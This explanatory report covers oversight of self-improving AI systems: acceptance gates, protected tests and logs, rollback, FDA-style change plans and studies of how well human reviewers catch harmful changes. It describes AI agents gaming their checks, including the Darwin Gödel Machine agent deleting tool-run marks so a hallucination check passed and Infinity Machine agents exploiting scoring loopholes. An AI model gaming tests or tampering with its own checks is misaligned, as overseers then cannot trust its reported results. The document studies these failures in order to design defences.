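# Human oversight and audit design in early deployment of self-improving AI systems

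## What self-improving AI systems change and what oversight is for

A self-improving AI system proposes or makes lasting changes to itself or its successor in order to perform better. The change may be a new line in its instructions, a rewritten piece of software, or a training run for the next model. Human oversight means deciding which changes take lasting effect, checking how they turn out, and undoing the bad ones. The companies that build the most capable models already need this oversight, because they use those models to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research.

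In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. The wider definition also covers much simpler systems. In an invented example with illustrative figures, a shop uses an agent (an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. Each month the agent makes 1,000 changes to its own prompts, skills and tool code. Twenty of them are harmful, but nobody knows in advance which ones. One might be an instruction to approve refunds without checking the order number, which the agent adopted because customers who get quick refunds leave high ratings.

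### One turn of the cycle

Self-improving AI systems repeatedly propose changes, test them, and keep the ones that do well. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code, is a clear example. It is named after the Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003 for an agent that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the newer system relies on tests.

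*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improving system that starts from a single coding agent. A step that the designers wrote by hand uses the agent's past test results and current code to produce an instruction about what to improve. The agent edits its own code accordingly, and the new version is scored on a set of coding tasks. Successful versions go into an archive, and the next round starts from a version drawn from that archive, which need not be the latest or the best. The system keeps an archive because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one, and a system that built only on its best version so far would get stuck.

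The instruction-writing step is the part that the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change. Its designers could accept this limit because the machine's job is coding and it modifies itself by editing code, so getting better at its job also makes it better at modifying itself. This is not true of jobs that don't involve coding. Zhang and colleagues give the example of poetry, where writing better poems would not make a system better at modifying its own code. Similarly, the support agent could become very good at calming angry customers and remain a poor programmer.

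A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. The first hyperagent is deliberately simple, with only a model whose weights never change, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and may modify any part of the codebase. When choosing a parent for the next round, the system is more likely to pick a version with a higher score and fewer working offspring.

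On a coding benchmark, the hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they did much better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also gave themselves a persistent memory and a way to track their own performance. Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents from paper review and reward design to grading Olympiad-level mathematics solutions. The transferred agents were still good at producing improved graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The system had become better at making improvements, not only at its original tasks.

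In the main experiments, the system could not change the underlying model, the tests, or the rule for choosing parents. Parts that a system may not change by itself are its protected parts. Zhang and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system would be able to rewrite these as well, and they report preliminary trials in which the parent-choosing rule was open to change. They ran everything under human oversight in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They also say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. A fixed benchmark is also far harder to satisfy in the wrong way than the support agent's "test", which is largely whether customers seem happy.

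### What can change

Researchers have built systems that revise almost every layer of themselves. From the shallowest to the deepest, the layers are:

- memory: notes that the system stores and reads again in later sessions
- prompts: the standing instructions that the model receives before each task
- skills: written procedures or small programs that the system loads for a particular kind of task, such as handling a damaged parcel
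- tool code: the programs through which the system acts, such as the one that issues a refund
- harness code: the software around the model that runs it, gives it tools and memory, and scores and records its work
- model weights: the numbers that training sets, which a system can alter by training on data it generated
- successor models: the next model, for which the current one writes training code, runs experiments or prepares data

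A self-generated change is any lasting change that the system writes at any of these layers. The support agent works only in the layers at the top of the list, while a frontier laboratory's research agents may work in all of them. The depth of a change is a poor guide to its danger, since one bad line in a prompt can cause many wrongful refunds, while a large rewrite of the harness may only make it faster.

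### Why a change is harder to review than an answer

If the support agent gives a wrong answer, it affects one customer, and a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the reply with the question. If the agent rewrites its refund instructions, the new wording applies to every later conversation until somebody removes it. The reviewer then has to judge a policy by its effect on cases that have not come up yet.

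Later versions also inherit the change and build on it. Suppose the agent drops the order-number check in March and in April writes three new skills that assume the check is gone. Restoring the check in May would then break those skills. Anthropic describes a more serious form of this problem in whole models, where the rare cases of misalignment in today's models (conduct that departs from what the developers intended) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. An attacker could also exploit this inheritance. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, that research agents inside laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, and that whoever compromised one could subtly influence the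 development of future systems.

The third difficulty is the worst, because a change can alter the evidence by which people judge it. Suppose the support agent starts closing conversations a little sooner, before annoyed customers reach the rating screen. The average rating goes up, and a reviewer who looks only at the rating will see an improvement and approve the change. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because the loop keeps whatever raises the score. The performance trackers that the hyperagents wrote for themselves carry the same risk. They were useful, but a faulty one would have misled every later version that relied on it. This is the main reason to keep tests and logs among the protected parts.

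A self-improving system's changes to itself are in one respect easier to supervise than its answers, because they can wait. A customer expects a reply in seconds, but the operator can hold a new prompt until the next day, test it on a copy of the system, and compare it with the old one. After installing the new prompt, the operator can often still restore the old one. Oversight of self-improvement depends heavily on using this delay well, and a company that installs every change immediately loses the chance to test it first.

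### Control, oversight and the three safeguards

People use "human oversight" loosely to mean any human involvement. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that this is harmful because laws and standards then require something nobody has defined. They distinguish control from oversight and call the two together supervision. Control happens before or during an action and aims to prevent failure. They define it, following the management literature, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid future ones.

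Anthropic uses both control and oversight to monitor its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the control system is an automated monitor that checks every action by an agent on the company's most-used internal platform before execution. In August 2026, it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The oversight system examines activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most pressing to people, so humans do very little of the oversight.

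Control and oversight fail in different ways. Control needs either limits defined beforehand or a person able to judge on the spot. Manheim and Homewood add that designers cannot build adequate limits where the context shifts or the scope of action is open, and a system that rewrites itself shifts the context by design. Putting a person in the loop does not help if their job is to approve what the computer has already decided, because the process is still automated and only appears to involve human judgement. Oversight depends on understanding, so an audit of the logs is useful only if the auditor can work out from them what happened. Oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control, because whoever spots a bad change must be able to stop it.

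Three safeguards apply these ideas to self-generated changes. A confidence threshold is the score above which a change is accepted without a person reading it. An adversarial probe is a test designed to make the system or its checks fail, such as a planted fault. A periodic human audit is a scheduled review in which people examine a sample of accepted changes or the process that accepted them.

The threshold is a form of control and belongs to the acceptance gate, the set of checks a change must pass before it takes lasting effect. Audits are a form of oversight. Probes are harder to classify, but Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, in which people attack their own system to find its weak points, as active, preventative oversight. A person who reads a proposed change before it is installed could count as either control or oversight. Manheim and Homewood's comparison is a factory line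 with a quality inspector at the end, which can be described as a machine with a separate overseer or as a single system that includes a human. They let management choose between the two, provided it records its choice and what the inspector is supposed to achieve.

### Early deployment and the present scale

Early deployment is the period when a system has just come into real use and its operators have little record of how its changes turn out. It begins before any customer sees the product, when the shop's own staff start to rely on the support agent or an AI laboratory's researchers first put a new model to work. For a laboratory, this internal stage may matter more than the release, because that is when the model helps to build the next one. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on that internal Anthropic platform in August 2026.

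Estimates of how much work AI does depend on what is counted. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, measured as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Before the release of the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. It isn't possible to tell from line counts who decided what to build or how carefully anyone read the result, but Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

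The company's second figure concerns tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs. Anthropic's index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human in the loop. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the measured work reached level 5. A person therefore still set the tasks that Claude led. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an agent based on Claude classified the 15,000 tasks in the sample. The system being measured thus helped to produce the measurement, though this may well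 be the only practical way to classify so many tasks.

Google DeepMind's account is more cautious. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report for that model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The 88% is what remains after subtracting the changes that staff handed almost entirely to an agent. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* puts the share of those changes at 11.9% in September. It was 7.5% in April, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The same article states that a person checks every change before release, so the remaining 12% are reviewed too.

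The finding of no acceleration rests on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, which is thin evidence. By late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement for the recent leap in its models' abilities, while promising to retain human oversight (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). OpenAI instead tracks the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that this share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success varied widely with the kind of work, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves finished models.

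Lines, tasks, code changes and success rates are different measures, so they can't be used to rank the three companies. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from the laboratories on how much of their research is automated, and no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Outsiders can check little of this. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

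## Sorting self-generated changes by possible harm

The shop's staff cannot read all 1,000 of the support agent's monthly changes with equal care, and most of the changes don't need it. A new greeting for returning customers can do little damage, while a new refund rule can cost the shop a lot of money within days. The first step in designing oversight is therefore to sort changes by how much harm they would do if they were bad, separately from how likely they are to be bad.

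### Four properties of a change

Severity is how bad a single failure would be. Reach is how many conversations, customers or later versions the change touches. Reversibility is how completely the operator can undo its effects, and time to detection is how long the change would probably run before anyone noticed a problem. Severity, reach and time to detection multiply together, so a bad instruction that runs for thirty days does roughly thirty times the damage of one that staff catch on the first day. Reversibility determines how much of that damage remains afterwards.

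For the support agent, the sorting might look like this (the ratings are illustrative):

| Change | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Time to detection | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier greeting | Low | Every conversation | Full | Days | Automatic checks |
| New skill for damaged parcels | Moderate | Some conversations | Nearly full | A week or so | Automatic checks |
| Refunds without an order number | High | Every refund | Partial, since the money has gone | Weeks, because ratings rise | A person |
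| Permission to delete customer records | High | Every customer | Only from backups | Possibly months | A person |
| Shorter log entries | None directly | Every later audit | None | Possibly never | A person |

Severity alone is a poor guide for sorting changes. For example, shortening the logs harms no customer, but it makes every other harmful change harder to find, and nobody can recover details that the system never recorded.

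Regulators are considering a similar approach for medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), asked in August for public comment on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's paper uses two axes. One runs from devices that only give information to devices that act without supervision, and the other measures how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. Its axes cover severity and independence well, but reviewers of a system that rewrites itself also need to ask whether a bad change would be noticed and could be undone, because the system's mistakes persist.

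The sorting rule should depend on what a change touches, never on the agent's description of it. A simple program can tell whether an edit alters the refund tool, but it can't reliably tell whether a "minor clarification" is minor. If one prompt contains both the greeting and the refund policy, every change of tone becomes a high-consequence change. The operator can mostly avoid this by putting the refund policy in its own file. A new greeting could still promise every caller a refund, so even changes in the lowest class have to pass tests.

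### Changes that always need a person

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's rule puts 50 of the 1,000 monthly changes in a high-consequence class and the other 950 in an ordinary class, and that 2 of the 50 and 18 of the 950 are harmful. A high-consequence change is about twice as likely to be harmful as an ordinary one (4% against 1.9%), but 18 of the 20 harmful changes are ordinary. A shop that reads only the 50 will guard against its worst losses but miss most of its harmful changes, which automatic checks, probes and audits then have to catch.

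A person should approve every change of the following kinds before it takes effect:

- any change to a protected part, such as a test or a log
- new permissions, and new tools that act on the outside world, for example by paying money, deleting data or writing to many customers at once
- changes to the rules on money, safety or customers' legal rights
- changes with effects that the operator could not undo
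- changes that would reduce what staff can see
- in an AI laboratory, training runs that alter a model in use or help to produce its successor

This list should stay short. Each entry takes up reviewers' attention, and if the class included half of the agent's work, they would end up approving changes they had not read.

### Why the checks must be out of the system's reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is the clearest case of a self-improving system defeating a check. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had it try to fix a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes made up results for software tools it had never run. The harness left a mark in the record whenever a tool actually ran, and a check used these marks to detect invented results. One agent earned a perfect score after only two changes in its line of descent. It had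 removed the marks, which its instructions had told it to leave alone, so the check could no longer detect invented results even though the fault was still there.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent because they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could read it. This was not enough, because the check relied on records that the agent could still edit. Protecting a test therefore requires protecting everything it reads. The best agent in the same run that did not cheat scored 1.67 out of 2, so selecting by score alone would have favored the one that cheated. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Probes can estimate how often models tamper with their harness, but even a single success can distort every later comparison.

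Tests and logs need protection because people use them to judge every change. Permissions need it because a system that controlled its own permissions could give itself access to everything else. The acceptance gate needs it because loosening the gate weakens the check on every later change, which is worse than any one bad change.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with this division built in. An editable "genome" holds what the agent might have legitimate reason to change: its prompts, tools, skills, memory and procedure for making improvements. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade is in a "kernel" it cannot write to: the scoring programs, hidden test data, version archive, spending limits and gate. The agents work in sandboxes without the kernel's code, so they can't read the hidden grades either.

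A protected test can still be a bad one. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent chose the problem of sorting a list with as few comparisons as possible and wrote the scoring program itself. Three automatic checks replaced human approval: a trial on known cases, an attack by a second agent, and a later check of the result by an agent that had not seen the scoring program. All three missed that the scoring was reversed, so worse solutions would have earned higher scores. The mistake did no harm because the run found no improvement, but it is a good reason to have a person approve new tests as well as changes to old ones.

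### Infinity Machine's acceptance gate

Once the protected parts are in place, the gate can decide which of the remaining changes to accept. In Infinity Machine, a change to the genome goes through these steps:

1. The agent that proposes improvements studies recent runs and writes one limited edit. With it comes a statement of the evidence, the cause of the weakness and the tasks that the edit should help.
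2. The kernel checks which files the edit touches. It may alter at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and the kernel's own files must remain identical to the last byte.
3. The kernel runs the old and new versions on two sets of small programming problems, one of which it holds back as a check on whether gains carry over.
4. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, a margin meant to allow for random variation.
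5. It also rejects the edit if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent, the version in use.
6. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.

The system also compares the predictions from the first step with the results and gives less work to an improving agent whose predictions keep failing. This is useful because a change that works for reasons its author did not predict deserves more suspicion than one that works as expected.

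The gate has graded only one change that the system derived from its own experience. The change consisted of four pieces of advice, including a reminder to list approaches that earlier runs had already tried. It raised the score on the open tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-back score at 1.000. It also made the agent run more experiments, which raised the cost to 2.02 times the incumbent's, and the gate rejected it. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Ganesan also notes that it is a policy question for a human whether so small a gain is worth twice the cost.

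Only one change was graded, so the record shows little beyond the fact that the cost limit works. The rule that sends gains above 0.3 to a person could never have applied, because the scale ends at 1 and a version that already scores 0.927 can gain at most 0.073. The operator of such a gate has to set that threshold according to how much the score can still rise, or add harder tasks as the system improves.

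### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger record. Its harness surrounds an ordinary agent and lets it write rules for itself in plain language, while the model's weights stay fixed. After each turn, the harness scores the agent's work and checks whether the scores have stalled or dropped. If a more detailed check confirms a failure, the harness saves the session and notifies the agent, which diagnoses the failure and writes a rule to prevent it. The rule applies provisionally while the harness tests it, and is kept only if it passes the gate.

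In the main test, the harness replays up to three saved sessions in which the failure occurred, along with up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent did well on some measure. To be kept, a rule must raise the score it was meant to fix by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions. It must also not lower any measured score in any replayed session by 0.05 or more, regardless of improvements elsewhere. If replay is impossible or inconclusive, the harness checks whether the failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions. This fallback is much weaker because it includes no protected cases and so cannot detect damage elsewhere.

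Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, covering everyday apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and a shop, for a total of 16 pairs of runs with and without the harness. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections, and in 211 of those (55%) the rule had fixed the problem it was written for but harmed a protected case. In one instance the task-completion score fell by 0.60. A gate that tested only whether the rule fixed its target problem would have accepted all 211. The true rate of such side effects may be higher, because the harness checked at most two protected cases at a time.

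This is the best available evidence that a change needs testing on more than its own purpose. It is weaker evidence that the gate improves results. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were large enough to rule out chance. The researchers also did not test an agent that keeps every rule it writes, which would have isolated the gate's effect. On the command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, the gate retired no rules, which suggests that the fallback filters out very little. The harness cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for the scoring.

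Rules that are harmless individually can do damage together. In one pair of runs on the everyday apps, the harness began with a lead of 0.017 and ended 0.016 behind, as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention or contradicted one another, but which of these happened cannot be determined from their data. A separate guard that replayed saved sessions under all the rules did not prevent the decline, because it checked for drops of at least 0.05 in individual cases and the loss was small and spread across cases.

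In theory, Infinity Machine's gate has the same weakness, because it compares each new version only with the one before it. Ten changes in a row could each lower the score on the same set of tasks by a little under 0.03, for a total loss of nearly 0.3, without the gate rejecting any of them. An operator can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed one that a person approved, and by limiting how many rules may be active at once.

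### Why a surprisingly large gain needs review

When a change produces a very large gain in score, it should be held back until a person finds out where the gain came from. A very large gain is more likely than a modest one to come from a broken test, because real improvement is usually hard, while a loophole in the scoring can raise the score by almost any amount. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's case, a perfect score after two changes should have been a warning in itself.

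Infinity Machine's research runs contain several examples. The agents were solving outside problems, and those solutions do not go through the gate for self-changes, but the agents had the same incentive to exploit the scoring. One task asked for the smallest possible model that could add ten-digit numbers. In two and a half minutes, an agent cut its model from five adjustable numbers to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. In a search for planets around other stars, agents filled their list with glitches and easy finds that the scoring program accepted. When Ganesan tightened the scoring, the same list's score fell from 94.5 points to 30.5. Of the 39 runs that beat their starting version, eight owed their gain at least partly to a scoring fault that Ganesan later fixed.

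A limit on large gains will miss some exploits. On another problem, about quantum error correction, a loophole let an invalid answer score 0.8127 against 0.80 for a valid one. That gain of about 0.013 is far below any sensible limit for human review. Large gains can also be real. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from solving 20% of the problems on a coding benchmark to 50%, though over many steps. The right response to a large gain is therefore to hold the change and inspect it rather than reject it automatically. Inspection can take little effort. In two of Ganesan's four cases of gaming, the agent had described the exploit in its own notes or final message before Ganesan found it in the scores.

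### What versioning and rollback can undo

A gate will let some harmful changes through, so the operator needs to be able to restore an earlier version. This requires at least a complete copy of each version, with a record of its parent, the reason for the change, the test results and who or what accepted it. The Self-Healing Harness stores the case, the measure and the improvement that justified each rule it keeps, so a later reviewer can question the specific evidence for that rule.

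*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) takes this idea further with ActiveGraph, a system in which the log is the primary record and the agent's current state is worked out from it. New entries are added at the end and never overwrite old ones. A change to the agent's rules is an entry like any other, so an operator can rebuild the agent as it was just before the change. The operator can also "fork" a run, which means copying it up to a chosen point and continuing with one thing different. If a run has 200 steps and the new setting applies from step 150, the first 149 are reused from the record. This would let the operator compare a proposed change with the present version without repeating the whole run. Nakajima says the design makes this possible but has not tested it on a self-improving agent.

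Replaying the log restores the record but doesn't undo what a tool has already changed in the outside world. If the support agent paid 200 wrong refunds, restoring the old prompt will prevent more of them but won't bring back the money. Rollback also can't recall a message, make a leaked address private again, or win back a customer who has left. Operators should therefore sort changes by whether their effects can be reversed. The text of almost any change is easy to reverse, so an operator who asks only whether the old version can be restored will rate nearly every change as reversible.

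Undoing a bad change can also be difficult inside the system, because later changes may depend on it, as with the skills that assumed the order-number check was gone. The operator may then have to remove a whole chain of changes and test the result as if it were new. A laboratory can easily restore a model's old weights, but it may already have trained the model's successor on data that the faulty model generated. Logs should be exempt from rollback, because restoring an old log would erase the evidence of what the bad version did.

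### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers a model for overseeing important changes that are too numerous to approve one by one. In the United States, a device maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, this could mean a new application for every significant update. At the end of 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

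A plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and install them, including criteria that each change must meet, fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of carrying out the plan and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

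A plan may cover automatic software changes as well as those that involve people, but the permission holds only for changes that follow the plan. The FDA issued the current final version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is. European Union law has a comparable rule for changes that a provider determines in advance.

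Under the American law, manufacturers can bring some devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A series of small updates therefore cannot gradually lower the standard that the next device has to meet. A fixed, human-approved baseline would do the same for a self-improving system.

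The shop could write such a plan for its 950 ordinary changes. The description would allow the agent to reword replies and add skills for common questions, but not to change refunds, permissions or protected parts. The protocol would contain the gate, with its tests, margins and cost limit. The impact assessment would state what could still go wrong and how staff would notice. The 50 high-consequence changes would fall outside the plan and go to a person one at a time.

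The comparison with medical devices fails in two ways. A device maker knows roughly what it intends to change, whereas the support agent invents its changes as it goes, so the shop can set limits on them but can't list them in advance. The FDA is also independent of the companies that submit plans. Unless somebody outside the team that runs the agent approves the shop's plan, people who benefit from a loose plan will write it without an independent check.

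## What human reviewers catch and how much they can review

The shop's plan sends 50 high-consequence changes a month to a person, and a cautious manager might want a person to read all 1,000. The protection from either arrangement depends on the reviewers' catch rate (the share of harmful changes they detect) and how many hours they have.

### The cost of reading everything

If a careful review takes 20 minutes, reading all 1,000 changes takes 333 hours a month, the full working time of about two people. If these reviewers catch 70% of harmful changes, they will stop 14 of the 20, and the other 6 will take effect. Reading only the 50 high-consequence changes takes less than 17 hours, but at the same catch rate it stops on average 1.4 of the 2 harmful changes in that class and none of the 18 outside it. These figures are illustrative.

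Having a second person read every change would take another 333 hours. If the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, only about 2 harmful changes would get past both. In practice the number would probably be higher, because a change subtle enough to fool one careful reader is likely to fool another.

The shop's staff could also read faster. With 100 hours a month, they could read 300 randomly chosen changes carefully and catch about 4 harmful ones, or they could spend six minutes on each of the 1,000. Quick reading catches more only if it finds over 21% of the harmful changes. Careful reading would catch more if staff picked the 300 by risk instead of at random.

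*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired. In it, safety is highest when the system sends only some actions for approval, because every request makes the reviewer a little more likely to approve the next one without reading it. No human reviewers took part, so operators can't use the model to determine the best share of actions to send. The 70% reviewer performance it assumes is also generous, since people did worse in most of the experiments described below.

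### Code review in open-source AI projects

Public software projects give some idea of how human review has held up as AI writes more of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied changes that 224 organisations merged into open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. These are the results for June 2026:

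| Type of change | Reviewed by another person | Comments per thousand lines, as a share of the early-2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 79% | 46% |
| Detected AI use | 71% | 36% |
| From a fleet account | 20% | 20% |

Fleet accounts are the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues defined them by volume alone and did not check how much of the accounts' work AI had written. The baseline comment rate is 3.96 per thousand lines, measured on changes from all other accounts in early 2024.

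People reviewed 77% or 78% of ordinary changes in early 2024, and that share has hardly moved since. The gap between AI-assisted changes and the rest disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors, so it may come from a few projects that merge many changes. The fleet accounts' review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to 20%, but much of that fall comes from projects that became active later. In projects that were active throughout the study, the June rate was 44%.

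Comments per line of code have fallen much further than comments per change, mainly because changes have become longer. The monthly totals from Bodkin and colleagues imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. AI-assisted changes were longer still, at about 770 lines, and also drew about 1.1 comments.

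Comments are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and leave no comment, so better code would also lower the comment rate. An automated reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems, or the human reviewer may raise them in a meeting. The line count also includes files that programs generated, which nobody needs to read closely. But a reviewer can also leave several comments on variable names and still miss that the change is harmful. The split by AI use is rough too, because the researchers could detect AI only where it left a trace, such as a coding agent's signature.

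*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) measured attention more directly, by tracking reviewers' eyes as they read code with and without labels marking parts of it as AI-generated. It did not test whether the reviewers found the faults the researchers had planted, which an operator also needs to know because attention is useful only if it leads to detection.

### Faults that pass every visible check

Experiments with planted faults can measure the catch rate directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they still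 resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). At that rate, about 12 of the support agent's 20 harmful changes would get past reviewers.

The participants mostly did not know when they had missed a defect. In 79% of the failed cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator can't rely on reviewers to say when a task is beyond their ability. Time was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Typing was a poor sign of scrutiny, since those who resolved a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

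Programming skill also mattered, with the seven advanced programmers resolving 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the support agent's tool code, this favors a reviewer who knows the programming language over one who has only used agents a lot. The share resolved also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions had done. Some of that gain may be practice, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and seems worth doing.

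A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it is a problem for reviewers of self-generated changes, who will usually have seen a long run of harmless changes before each harmful one, since 98% of the changes in the example are harmless.

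Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this problem is inherent in human oversight. Oversight matters most in rare events and in situations that demand deep familiarity and skill, but automation leaves people least prepared for these cases. The paper adds that supervising erodes the abilities it requires.

### What a high approval rate means

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early account of the company's coding agent, reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. They have reason to read a plan, because it determines the work that follows.

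A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of the requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, and a perfect reviewer of the support agent's changes would approve 98%. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have almost the same approval rate. To tell the two reviewers apart, an operator has to know which requests were harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant some harmful requests.

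Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that screens each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

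The experiment probably understates how well people review when they care about the result, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces manual approval. The result is still hard to dismiss, since the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous and a harmful change to a refund policy would be much harder to spot. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

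People also avoid tiresome approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A shop that asked its staff to approve every new greeting could expect something similar. It should keep requests few and present each one in a form that people can judge, such as a summary of what the agent will do differently, with sample replies from before and after. Spreading the 50 high-consequence reviews over the month may also help, although a 20-minute review is very different from a one-line request, and nobody has shown that attention falls at the same rate for both.

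### Fewer interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's own staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that staff were giving the agent more independence and getting better results.

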